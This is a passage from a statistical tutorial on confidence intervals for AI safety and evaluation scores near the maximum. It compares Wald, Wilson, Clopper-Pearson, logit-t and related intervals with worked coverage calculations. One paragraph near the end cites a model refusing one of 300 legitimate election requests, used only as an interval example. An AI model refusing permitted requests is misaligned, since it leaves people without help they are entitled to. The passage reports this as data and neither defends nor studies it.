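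The function with the power −2/3 has no simple formula, but near the maximum score it behaves like the cube root of the failure rate. Similarly, the arcsine behaves like the square root and the logit like the logarithm. For Dataset A, the function gives an interval from 0.939 to 0.997, which lies between the arcsine and logit intervals.

The table compares the expansion with exact binomial probabilities for 1,000 prompts at a true pass rate of 0.98.

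| Transformation | Power of p(1 − p) in g' | Misses above / below, predicted | Misses above / below, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wald) | 0 | 4.3% / 0.7% | 3.8% / 1.3% |
| Arcsine | −1/2 | 3.1% / 1.9% | 3.8% / 2.1% |
| Skewness-cancelling | −2/3 | 2.7% / 2.3% | 2.0% / 2.1% |
| Logit | −1 | 1.9% / 3.1% | 2.0% / 3.3% |

The logit interval over-corrects and so tends to understate safety, which many evaluators will prefer to the Wald interval's tendency to overstate it. Brown and colleagues find that the logit interval has good coverage when the true proportion is not close to 0 or 1, but that it is unnecessarily long, with a greater expected length than even the Clopper-Pearson interval.

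The predictions and the exact figures differ partly because a pass/fail test can produce only whole numbers of failures. Exactly 12 failures occur in 1.7% of samples, and the rate of misses above is 3.8% or 2.0% depending on whether the interval for that result contains 0.98. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) restates the theorem by the statistician Peter Hall that justifies expansions of this kind. One of its requirements, Cramér's condition, excludes variables that take only separate values, such as pass/fail results and rubric marks. For these variables, the expansion leaves out jumps of the same order of magnitude as the skewness term. The condition for g is a sound guide to the direction of a transformation's error, but it can't give exact coverage for a particular test.

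### Checking the condition, and the term that remains

Published conditions for removing skewness can look different because many divide by the true standard error instead of the estimated one. Taniguchi and Puri (1995), in *Higher Order Asymptotic Theory for Normalizing Transformations of Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, derive a general condition of this type, which gives the power −1/3 for a proportion.

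The method used above gives the same answer if it starts from the mean divided by its true standard error. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) gives the skewness term for that statistic as −γ(x² − 1)φ(x)/(6√n). Repeating the steps with this term gives g''/g' = −γ/(3σ), and so −1/3. The arcsine provides a second check because it makes the true and estimated standard errors equal, so both routes should leave the same error. Both leave γ(1 + x²/2)φ(x)/(6√n). Evaluators have to estimate the standard error, so −2/3 is the relevant power for a safety score.

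Taniguchi and Puri also show when one transformation can both stabilise the variance and remove the skewness. A well-known case is Fisher's z, ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), for a correlation coefficient r. Vrbik (2022), in *Fisher Transformation via Edgeworth Expansion*, finds that even Fisher's z gives a substantially more accurate normal approximation after a small further correction for skewness. For a proportion, one transformation can do both only at p = 0.5, where the scores have no skewness.

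With the power −2/3, one first-order term remains, γφ(x)/(6√n), which at x = 1.96 is less than an eighth of the original error. It arises because, when scores have a long lower tail, the sample mean lies above the true mean in slightly more than half of all samples. An increasing transformation can't change that, because the transformed mean lies above the transformed true score in exactly the same samples. A slightly stronger transformation (a power of about −0.75 at 95%) could remove the whole error at one chosen confidence level, but not at others.

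A more general remedy also shifts the interval slightly. In *Normalizing Transformations and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, Konishi (1991) combines a transformation with corrections for bias and skewness. He shows that the resulting interval is second-order accurate, meaning that the first-order errors are gone. Errors that shrink in proportion to 1/n remain, and they can be large when only a handful of failures are expected.

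### Transformed intervals for prediction error

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, use the arcsine to build such an interval for a machine learning model's classification error rate, the share of cases that the model puts in the wrong category. They estimate this rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Their interval for the transformed error rate is the estimate plus or minus the multiplier times √(1/(4n)), the same standard error as above.

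The transformation didn't fix Bates and colleagues' ordinary cross-validation intervals. In one simulation with 100 observations, intervals that should have missed 10% of the time missed 18%. Each observation is used for both training and testing, so the errors are correlated, and a standard error that assumes independence is too small on any scale. When they estimated the true uncertainty with nested cross-validation, the arcsine interval widened by 23% on average and misses fell to 8%. The same problem arises when evaluation prompts come in related groups, where a correct standard error matters more than the choice of g.

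Samyak, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests*, apply the five-step recipe with a logarithm and with a square root. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and they wanted an interval for its average squared error. Squared errors have a long tail of high values (safety scores have a long tail of low ones), so untransformed intervals more often lay wholly below the true error than wholly above it.

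The logarithm made the misses on the two sides more equal but barely changed their total. Across nine simulated regression settings, the simplest 90% interval missed 13.5% of the time on average without a transformation and 13.2% with the logarithm. The expansion predicts this pattern, because its first-order corrections on the two sides cancel. The interval missed more than 10% of the time because its standard error ignored correlation between the errors. When Samyak and colleagues used a standard error that allowed for this correlation, the interval missed less than 10% of the time in most settings, with or without the logarithm.

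## Which interval works for pass/fail scores near 100%?

The logit interval uses a better scale than the Wald interval, but it still relies on a standard error estimated from the sample, so it can't be calculated when every prompt passes. Pass/fail scores don't require this estimate, because if the true pass rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Evaluators can calculate this for any candidate value of p.

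### The Wilson interval

The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed an interval of this kind in 1927. It contains every candidate rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed pass rate. The Wald interval uses the same condition with p̂ in place of p under the square root.

In Dataset A, p̂ is 0.98. If the true rate were 0.94, the standard error would be 0.024 and p̂ would be 1.7 standard errors away, so 0.94 is in the interval. p̂ would be 2.2 standard errors from a true rate of 0.92 and 2.1 from a true rate of 0.995, so both are outside. The interval extends further below p̂ than above it because the standard error is larger for lower true rates.

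Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in p. With X passes and z = 1.96, its solutions are

[X + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

For Dataset A, this is (99.92 ± 3.35)/103.84, or 0.930 to 0.994. The interval needs no transformation because it can't exceed 1 and has a positive width even when every prompt passes.

Several evaluations from 2026 use the Wilson interval. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in language model output, rejects the Wald interval because 180 successes in 180 trials would give an interval from 1 to 1. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) studies how language models intervene to protect people, with 30 responses per condition. Many of its rates are exactly 0 or 1, and the 95% Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 runs from 0.886 to 1. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the Wilson interval for AI agents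 that operate computers, and says that its coverage is near nominal with as few as three runs, even at extreme success rates. This claim is too strong, because with three runs and a true success rate of 0.94, binomial probabilities give the 95% interval a coverage of only 83%.

### Agresti-Coull, Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson

The middle of the Wilson interval is (X + z²/2)/(n + z²), or 0.962 for Dataset A. Since z² is about 4, this is roughly the pass rate after adding two passes and two failures to the data. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) suggests adding these four imaginary results and then using the ordinary Wald formula. The general version adds z²/2 passes and z²/2 failures, which gives 0.926 to 0.999 for Dataset A. The Agresti-Coull interval always contains the Wilson interval, but its upper end can exceed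 1. With 100 prompts and one failure, it is 1.004.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval that starts from the distribution Beta(½, ½), which gives extra weight to pass rates near 0 and 1. After 98 passes and two failures, this becomes Beta(98.5, 2.5), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile, or 0.937 to 0.996. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) sets the upper end to 1 if every prompt passes. Malay Ghosh points out in a comment published with that paper that the starting distribution treats all values of arcsin(√p) as equally likely. The Jeffreys interval still differs from the arcsine interval because it takes its ends from a skewed distribution instead of assuming a normal one.

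The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.930, the pass rate at which the probability of 98 or more passes out of 100 is 2.5%. The upper end is 0.998, the rate at which the probability of 98 or fewer is 2.5%. Whatever the true rate, the interval therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above it and at most a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below it. The lower end is also the 2.5th percentile of a Beta(98, 3) distribution, and the upper end is the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(99, 2) distribution. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

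The table gives each interval for Dataset A.

| Interval | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.953 | 1.007 | 0.055 |
| Arcsine | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.055 |
| Arcsine with Anscombe's constants | 0.938 | 0.997 | 0.059 |
| Logit | 0.924 | 0.995 | 0.071 |
| Wilson | 0.930 | 0.994 | 0.065 |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.926 | 0.999 | 0.073 |
| Jeffreys | 0.937 | 0.996 | 0.058 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.068 |

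Robert Newcombe showed that the Wilson and logit intervals have the same midpoint on the logit scale. If p_L and p_U are the two solutions of Wilson's quadratic, the odds p_L/(1 − p_L) and p_U/(1 − p_U) multiply to the square of the observed odds. In Dataset A the observed odds are 49, so both intervals are centred on log 49, or 3.892. The logit interval extends 1.400 in each direction and the Wilson interval 1.305. In general, if the logit interval extends by w in each direction, the Wilson interval extends by 2 arcsinh(w/2), where arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. This is always less than w, so the Wilson interval fits inside the logit interval.

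The Wilson interval depends on the scale to which evaluators apply its condition. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) shows this for the F1 score, a measure of classifier accuracy that is an increasing function of a proportion. Evaluators can calculate Wilson limits for the proportion and convert them to F1 scores, or they can apply Wilson's condition directly to the F1 score, which leads to a fourth-degree equation and a different interval.

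### Exact coverage with 100 prompts

Coverage at a given true rate is a sum of binomial probabilities. For each possible number of passes k, evaluators work out the interval and check whether it contains p. The coverage is

C(p) = Σ I(k, p) · (n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k),

where I(k, p) is 1 if the interval for k passes contains p and 0 if it doesn't.

At a true pass rate of 0.98 with 100 prompts, the probabilities of zero to five failures are 13.3%, 27.1%, 27.3%, 18.2%, 9.0% and 3.5%, which leaves 1.5% for six or more. The Wilson interval contains 0.98 when there are at most four failures, so its coverage is 94.9%. The second column of the table lists the results whose interval contains 0.98, and the other columns give coverage at four true pass rates.

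| Interval | Failures for which it contains 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 to 7 | 87.7% | 86.6% | 63.3% | 9.5% |
| Arcsine | 1 to 5 | 95.1% | 85.2% | 61.6% | 9.1% |
| Arcsine with Anscombe's constants | 0 to 5 | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 9.1% |
| Logit, no interval for a perfect score | 1 to 4 | 96.6% | 81.7% | 61.6% | 0% |
| Logit, Clopper-Pearson for a perfect score | 0 to 4 | 96.6% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
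| Wilson | 0 to 4 | 96.6% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0 to 5 | 96.6% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 5 | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 5 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |

At a true pass rate of 0.98, coverage is 98.5% if the interval for exactly five failures includes 0.98, and 94.9% if it doesn't. None of these methods could have 97% coverage at that rate, because the interval for each number of failures either includes 0.98 or doesn't. Ranking the methods by their coverage at a single true rate is therefore unreliable.

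The plain arcsine interval does badly because it shrinks to a single value for a perfect score, here 0.990. Cutting it off at π/2 gives 0.990 to 1, which still doesn't contain 0.98. This interval includes failure rates only up to about 0.96/n, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval includes rates up to about 3.7/n. The standard error 1/(2√n) is a good approximation when many failures are expected, but with two expected failures the transformed score is far from normally distributed.

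The statistician Francis Anscombe proposed adding 3/8 to the passes and 3/4 to the prompts, which moves a perfect score below 1. With 100 passes out of 100, the adjusted rate is 0.996 and the interval runs from 0.975 to 0.9986. The interval now contains 0.98, and coverage at that true rate rises from 85.2% to 98.5%. But the upper end still folds back below 1, so the interval for a perfect score excludes a true rate of 0.999. Also capping the upper end at π/2 before back-transforming would raise coverage at 0.999 from 9.1% to 99.5%.

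The logit interval also depends on how evaluators handle a perfect score. In their comment on Brown and colleagues, Agresti and Coull suggest using the Clopper-Pearson limits in that case. They found that the logit interval then has similar coverage to the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, but is considerably more conservative in small samples.

### Erratic coverage and the 2001 recommendations

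Wald coverage drops at other pass rates too, as it did between 2,000 and 3,000 prompts at a rate of 0.999. At a rate of 0.995, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs to 94.5% with 591 prompts and then drops to 79.2% with 592, again because intervals from samples with a single failure begin to miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 prompts and drops to 85.2% at 954. Smaller jumps occur in the middle of the scale. At a true rate of 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 prompts but 91.9% with 40.

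Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues proved that in large samples its worst coverage is at most 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second. For the Wilson interval, these figures are 93.6% and 93.8%. Coverage inevitably fluctuates somewhat for any interval that depends only on the number of passes.

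Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 or fewer observations. For larger samples, they found little difference between these and the Agresti-Coull interval, and recommended Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest to present. They considered the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless users insist on coverage of at least the nominal level.

The recommended intervals have low coverage at some true rates close to 0 and 1. With 100 prompts, the Wilson interval for one failure ends at 0.9982. If the true rate is slightly higher than that, only a perfect score gives an interval that contains it, and coverage falls to 83.8%. Agresti and Coull showed that this low point moves closer to 1 as the sample grows, but coverage there does not improve. Brown and colleagues offer a correction based on the Poisson distribution, which approximates counts of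 rare events well. For one, two or three failures, it sets the upper end to 1 − 0.051/n, 1 − 0.355/n or 1 − 0.818/n, respectively. In Dataset A, this raises the upper end from 0.994 to 0.996.

Several statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed with its standard for judging intervals. George Casella objected to intervals that don't maintain their stated confidence: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" He favoured using brute-force computation to find the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage, a method that Blyth and Still introduced and he later refined. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is less harmful than too little, and measured how guaranteed coverage affects interval length. With 25 observations, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval was shorter than the Wilson interval for true rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, and shorter than the Agresti-Coull interval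 below 0.2 or above 0.8. The Jeffreys interval was shorter than the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, by at most 0.025.

In their reply, Brown and colleagues estimated that these guaranteed intervals could still be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys or Wilson interval, a difference they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee derived from one is approximate too. The Blyth-Still-Casella interval has another drawback, described in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013). Its 90% interval sometimes extends outside its 95% interval, which never happens with the Clopper-Pearson interval.

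### A test on classifier metrics

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares these intervals for text classifiers. Evaluators often measure a classifier by its recall, the share of relevant texts that it finds. Recall is a pass rate, but its sample size is the number of relevant texts, which can be very small when the relevant category is rare. For example, a filter tested on 2,000 messages, 30 of them harmful, has a sample size of 30 for recall. If its recall is 0.88, the Wald interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955.

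Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts at true rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. She compared the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals with several forms of bootstrap, each using 2,000 resamples. The percentile bootstrap, the simplest form, takes the middle 95% of the resampled means as its interval.

At a true rate of 0.95, the Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals each covered the true rate in only about 66% of samples of 20 texts. With 10 texts, the Wald interval covered it in 40.1% of samples and the bootstrap in 38.1%. Nearly all the misses came from perfect scores, which make up 60% of samples of 10. Both intervals have zero width when the score is perfect, in the bootstrap's case because resampling ten successes can only produce more successes. When the bootstrap missed, its lower end was usually above the true rate.

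Anglin repairs the percentile bootstrap by adding one success and one failure to the sample before resampling. For Dataset A, each resample then draws 102 results from a set of 99 passes and three failures. The interval becomes 0.931 to 1, compared with 0.95 to 1 without the repair. In the simulations, the repaired interval had at least 95% coverage for every rate and sample size Anglin presents. Adding two successes and two failures over-corrected at high rates, so more intervals fell entirely below the true rate.

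The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all performed well. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 texts and a true rate of 0.95, while the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%. Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval because it is simple and needs little computation, and keeps the repaired bootstrap for measures such as F1 that aren't plain proportions. The simulations stop at a true rate of 0.95, so they don't test the higher range where many safety scores lie. The exact calculations above also support using the Agresti-Coull interval in that range, since its coverage is at least 96.6% at all four true rates.

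The drawback of the Agresti-Coull interval is its width. In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) show that it has the greatest expected length of the approximate intervals they compare. In Dataset A it is even wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Guaranteed or average coverage?

The choice between the Clopper-Pearson interval and its shorter alternatives depends on what "95%" should mean. Under the traditional definition, coverage must be at least 95% at every possible true rate. Agresti and Coull think most people who use confidence intervals care instead about average performance over many problems. For 100 observations and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, they found average coverage of 96.5% for Clopper-Pearson, 95.1% for Wilson and 92.2% for Wald. Wilson coverage was below 90% for only 0.2% of possible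 rates.

Thulin reports the argument that minimum coverage often occurs in an uninteresting region close to 0 or 1, but adds that it matters to anyone who studies rates in that region. The argument is therefore weaker for safety scores near 100%. The true rates with low Wilson coverage are at the two ends of the scale, and half of them are between about 0.998 and 0.999. For a model that responds safely 99.85% of the time, a Wilson interval from 100 prompts has 86% coverage. For true rates between 0.01 and 0.99 and a sample of 250, Thulin finds minimum coverage of about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. Even with 2,000 observations, the minimum for Jeffreys and Wilson is no higher than 94%.

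Thulin also calculates that the guarantee makes the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. In Dataset A, the difference is just under 0.01. To get an expected width of 0.05, evaluators need about 40 more prompts with Clopper-Pearson than with Jeffreys. At a true rate of 0.95, they need 329 prompts instead of roughly 290.

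Total coverage and width don't show whether an interval misses above or below the true rate. A claim of minimum safety relies on the lower end of the interval, so it can be wrong only when the whole interval lies above the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval limits the chance of this error to 2.5% at every true rate. For the Wilson interval with 100 prompts, binomial calculations give a chance of at most 2.7% when the true rate is above 0.9. The chance is zero when the true rate is above 0.963, because even a perfect score gives a lower end of 0.963.

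The Wilson interval's low coverage near the maximum therefore comes from intervals that understate safety. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 5.1% of samples when that rate is 0.98, and in 7.9% when it is 0.99. This imbalance helps explain why Thulin leaves out the one-sided Wilson interval as a very poor performer. It also matters when someone claims that a model falls short of a required rate, such as 99%. If the model's true rate were exactly 99%, a Wilson interval from 100 prompts would wrongly support that claim 7.9% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a Clopper-Pearson interval.

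The Jeffreys interval is less suitable for safety claims, despite its good average coverage. A perfect score on 100 prompts gives it a lower end of 0.975. If the true rate is just below that, 8.2% of samples have a perfect score and so give an interval that overstates safety. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower end for a perfect score with the Clopper-Pearson value, 0.964. This removes the largest error, but the interval for one failure still starts at 0.954, and if the true rate is just below that, the adjusted method overstates safety in 5.3% of samples.

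Choosing Clopper-Pearson for its guarantee barely weakens a claim about a minimum level of safety. In Dataset A its lower end is 0.9296, compared with 0.9300 for Wilson, and nearly all of its extra width is at the upper end. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals at the 99% level to bound the probability of a harmful response. It also notes the drawback that, as samples accumulate, the bounds jump abruptly each time a harmful response appears.

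The Clopper-Pearson coverage guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent random draws with the same true pass rate. In a simulation by Anglin, each person contributed about 30 moderately similar texts, and an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored this grouping covered the true rate of 0.90 only about 65% of the time. A Clopper-Pearson interval that treated the texts as independent would have the same weakness.

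Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election requests, and Anthropic reported no margin of error. If the requests can reasonably be treated as independent, the Wilson interval for the true refusal rate is 0.06% to 1.9%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.01% to 1.8%. The Wald interval is −0.3% to 1.0%, which includes impossible negative values, and its upper limit is little more than half that of the other two.

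## Which interval works for graded scores near the maximum?

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals rely on a pass rate p determining the standard deviation of the pass/fail results, √(p(1 − p)). Graded scores with the same mean can have different standard deviations. If every response scored exactly 0.958, for example, the mean would be the same as Dataset B's, but the standard deviation would be zero.

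### Binomial intervals and graded scores

The pass/fail variance formula, μ(1 − μ), gives an upper limit on the variance of graded scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ. A score in this range is never smaller than its square, so the average squared score is at most μ. The variance is the average squared score minus μ², so it is at most μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). It equals this limit only when every score is exactly 0 or 1.

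An evaluator could still put the sum of Dataset B's scores, 47.9 out of 50, into the Wilson formula, which gives an interval of 0.863 to 0.988. The formula uses the binomial standard deviation, which is larger than that of the scores, so the interval tends to be too wide, sometimes by a lot. If half of a model's rubric marks are 5 and half are 4, the rescaled scores have a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The binomial standard deviation for that mean is 0.331, more than two and a half times as large.

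Another option is to convert the scores to passes and failures. If only a perfect score counts as a pass, Dataset B has 45 passes in 50 and a Wilson interval of 0.786 to 0.957. That interval is for the share of perfect responses and doesn't contain the observed mean score. The conversion also treats a 0.8 and a 0 as equally bad.

Evaluators can keep the mean as the target by rounding each score at random, so that a 0.8 becomes a pass with probability 0.8 and a failure otherwise. The chance of a pass then equals μ, and the Clopper-Pearson coverage guarantee holds if the prompts are independent. But the rounding adds noise, and two people analysing the same scores can get different intervals.

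### The logit-t interval

The logit-t interval applies the five-step recipe to the mean, with the logit as the transformation and a multiplier from Student's t distribution. If m is the sample mean, s the sample standard deviation and t the multiplier for n − 1 degrees of freedom, the interval on the logit scale is

log(m/(1 − m)) ± t · s / (√n · m(1 − m)).

For Dataset B, the logit of the mean is log(0.958/0.042), or 3.127. The standard error of the mean is 0.0229, and dividing it by 0.958 × 0.042 gives a standard error of 0.568 on the logit scale. With a multiplier of 2.01, the interval runs from 1.985 to 4.270 on the logit scale, or from 0.879 to 0.986 on the original score scale.

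The t interval for the same scores was 0.912 to 1.004. The logit-t interval stayed below 1 and extended 0.079 below the mean but only 0.028 above it. Its lower end was therefore about 0.88, so a reader who needs a mean score of at least 0.9 would reach different conclusions from the two intervals.

For the mean of continuous or rubric scores, Arawjo recommends a logit-transformed t interval with "a Clopper-Pearson fallback in zero-width cases". The evalstats package uses this interval by default. The transformation almost certainly applies to the mean rather than to individual scores, because a perfect score has an infinite logit and one of the study's test distributions consists mostly of perfect scores.

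If all 50 scores are 1, the fallback treats them as 50 passes and gives 0.929 to 1. This is valid for graded scores because the mean can't be lower than the share of perfect scores, so a lower limit for that share is also a lower limit for the mean. Identical scores below 1 also produce an interval of zero width. If all 50 scores are 0.8, the natural number of passes to use is their sum, 40, and the fallback gives 0.663 to 0.900.

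The switch to the fallback is abrupt. With 50 perfect scores, the fallback gives a lower end of 0.929. If one score drops to 0.8, the scores vary enough to use the logit-t interval, which is 0.971 to 0.9995. If it drops only to 0.99, the lower end is 0.9985. Slightly worse scores therefore raise the lower end, although they contain no new evidence that serious failures are rare. With pass/fail scores, one failure in 50 instead reduces the lower end to 0.863.

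### How well the logit matches skewed scores

A transformation g removes most of the first-order error from skewness when g''/g' equals −2γ/(3σ). For Dataset B, with a skewness of −4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16, that target is about 20. The logit has g''/g' = (2μ − 1)/(μ(1 − μ)), which is about 23 at a mean of 0.958. For pass/fail scores with the same mean, the target would be only 15. The logit suits Dataset B better than it suits pass/fail scores because Dataset B's imperfect scores vary.

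The reason is easiest to see in terms of the shortfall d, the distance of a score below 1. When the mean is close to 1, the logit roughly meets the condition if

(mean of d) × (mean of d³) / (mean of d²)² = 1.5.

This ratio is exactly 1 when all imperfect scores are equal, as in a pass/fail test. It is 1.29 for Dataset B. It reaches 1.5 if most scores are perfect and the shortfalls of the rest follow an exponential distribution, with small shortfalls common and large ones rare.

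The logit's g''/g' falls well short of the target when scores combine many small deductions with very rare serious failures. If half of all responses score 1, 49.5% score 0.9 and 0.5% score 0, the target is 57 but the logit's value is only 17, so the transformed interval still lies wholly above the true mean too often. The rubric marks split evenly between 4 and 5 have no skewness, so their target is zero, while the logit's value is about 7. This mismatch has a modest effect on coverage. With 50 marks, the expansion predicts that intervals lie wholly below the true mean 3.9% of the time and wholly above it 1.1% of the time.

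A good match doesn't guarantee good coverage in a small sample. I added up the probabilities of all possible samples of 50 from a population with Dataset B's proportions. The logit-t interval lies wholly above the true mean in 9.9% of samples and wholly below it in 2.6%, so its coverage is about 88%, which is better than the t interval's 83% but well short of 95%. The expansion predicts that the logit-t interval misses almost exactly 2.5% of the time on each side.

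All the misses above come from samples with no scores of 0 or 0.5 and one to four scores of 0.8. With three scores of 0.8, for example, the t interval starts at 0.974 and the logit-t interval starts at 0.963, which is still above the true mean of 0.958. With four, the logit-t interval starts at 0.9581 and barely misses the true mean. Samples with four scores of 0.8 account for 2.3 of the 9.9 percentage points.

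### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo tested the logit-t interval against its competitors on 14 continuous distributions between 0 and 1:

- Five are symmetric beta distributions, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. They run from flat to U-shaped, with scores piled up at both ends.
- Five are skewed beta distributions, including Beta(6, 0.35), which concentrates scores near 1, and its mirror image near 0.
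- One draws logits from a normal distribution and converts them back to scores.
- One has 70% perfect scores, with the rest from Beta(4, 2). Another has 70% zeros, with the rest from Beta(2, 4).
- One mixes two populations, 55% mostly low scores and 45% mostly high ones.

The rubric simulations used 13 distributions of marks from 1 to 5, made by rounding draws from normal distributions or mixtures of two normal distributions. For each distribution and each reported sample size (15, 30, 50, 80 and 100), Arawjo generated 2,000 datasets and counted how many intervals contained the true mean. With that many datasets, chance moves a coverage of 95% by about half a percentage point, so a worst case near 90% is a real shortfall.

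| Method | Continuous, average | Continuous, worst case | Rubric, average | Rubric, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t interval | 91.4% | 37.6% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 90.7% | 37.4% | 93.5% | 83.4% |
| Fitted beta | 93.5% | 84.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Logit-t | 95.1% | 90.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Normal-inverse-gamma | 96.1% | 90.8% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The logit-t interval is the only one of the five whose average coverage reached 95% on both kinds of score. For continuous scores, its coverage barely changed with sample size, from 95.4% with 15 scores to 95.1% with 100, while the t interval's coverage rose from 87.9% to 94.0%. The logit-t interval was only slightly wider on average, at 0.144 compared with 0.138 for the t interval. On rubric marks, it was slightly narrower than the t interval and still covered more often.

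The results table doesn't show which distribution produced the t interval's worst case of 37.6%. Samples that give zero-width intervals can't explain it at the reported sizes, since even when 70% of scores are perfect, a sample of 15 is all 1s only 0.5% of the time.

In the pass/fail simulations, Wilson coverage averaged 95.3% with a worst case of 90.8%, while Wald coverage averaged 82.6% over all sample sizes.

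### The normal-inverse-gamma and beta intervals

The strongest alternative is the normal-inverse-gamma interval, a Bayesian interval that treats the scores as normally distributed and places a weak prior on their unknown mean and variance. The prior that Arawjo gives for comparisons of rubric scores centres the mean at 0.5 with the weight of a single observation, as if one extra score of 0.5 had been added to the data. For Dataset B, this prior gives an interval of 0.902 to 0.996. The extra score lowers the interval's centre to 0.949 and also keeps the interval from collapsing when all the real scores are equal. However, the interval can extend above 1, and for 50 perfect scores it runs from 0.970 to 1.010.

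Arawjo also ranks the methods by interval score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses. Lower scores are better. For continuous scores, logit-t and normal-inverse-gamma were practically tied, at 0.1688 and 0.1684, and the t interval scored 0.1915. The normal-inverse-gamma interval was narrower and missed less often than logit-t, but its misses were larger. The reported penalties imply an average miss of 0.018, compared with 0.013 for logit-t. For rubric marks, logit-t scored better than normal-inverse-gamma.

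The fitted beta interval assumes that the scores follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). This distribution is a plausible choice because it can be strongly skewed and stays between 0 and 1. But the usual way of fitting it, maximum likelihood, uses the logarithm of 1 minus each score, which is infinite for a perfect score.

A common workaround replaces each score s with (s(n − 1) + 0.5)/n, where n is the number of prompts. This moves scores slightly away from 0 and 1. In Dataset B, a 1 becomes 0.99 and the average falls from 0.958 to 0.949. The shift depends on n, so two tests of the same model with different numbers of prompts would have different adjusted averages even if their original averages were equal.

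Beta distributions are more useful for quantities that evaluators never observe directly. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) model each task's hidden success probability with a mixture of beta distributions and observe only a few pass/fail attempts per task. The model can handle a perfect record on five attempts because it doesn't require the hidden probability to be exactly 1. On a mathematics competition with 30 tasks and five attempts at each, their intervals contained the reference value, based on 80 attempts per task, for all 20 AI models, but were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. They calculate the intervals by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the original scale, so an interval for a metric close to 1 could extend above 1.

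### Models for a spike at 1

A one-inflated beta model handles perfect scores separately. It assumes that a response scores exactly 1 with probability π and otherwise gets a score from a beta distribution with mean ν. The overall mean is

μ = π + (1 − π)ν.

In Dataset B, 90% of the scores are perfect and the other five average 0.58, so the overall mean is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.958. Modelling the score of 0 would require a second spike, at the bottom of the scale.

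Splitting the mean this way shows where the uncertainty comes from. If evaluators estimate ν by averaging the five imperfect scores, the delta method gives a standard error of 0.0237 for μ, close to the usual 0.0229. About 57% of the variance comes from not knowing how often responses are imperfect, and 43% from not knowing how bad the imperfect ones are. Only five scores are available to estimate how bad they are. Fitting a beta distribution can make that estimate look more precise, but only by assuming how imperfect scores are distributed, with little data to support the assumption.

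A fractional logit model doesn't assume that the distribution of scores has a particular shape. The economists Leslie Papke and Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed it in 1996 for outcomes that are fractions. It fits the mean with the formulas of logistic regression, which is normally used for yes/no outcomes, and calculates standard errors from the actual scatter of the scores. It can handle perfect scores unless every score is perfect.

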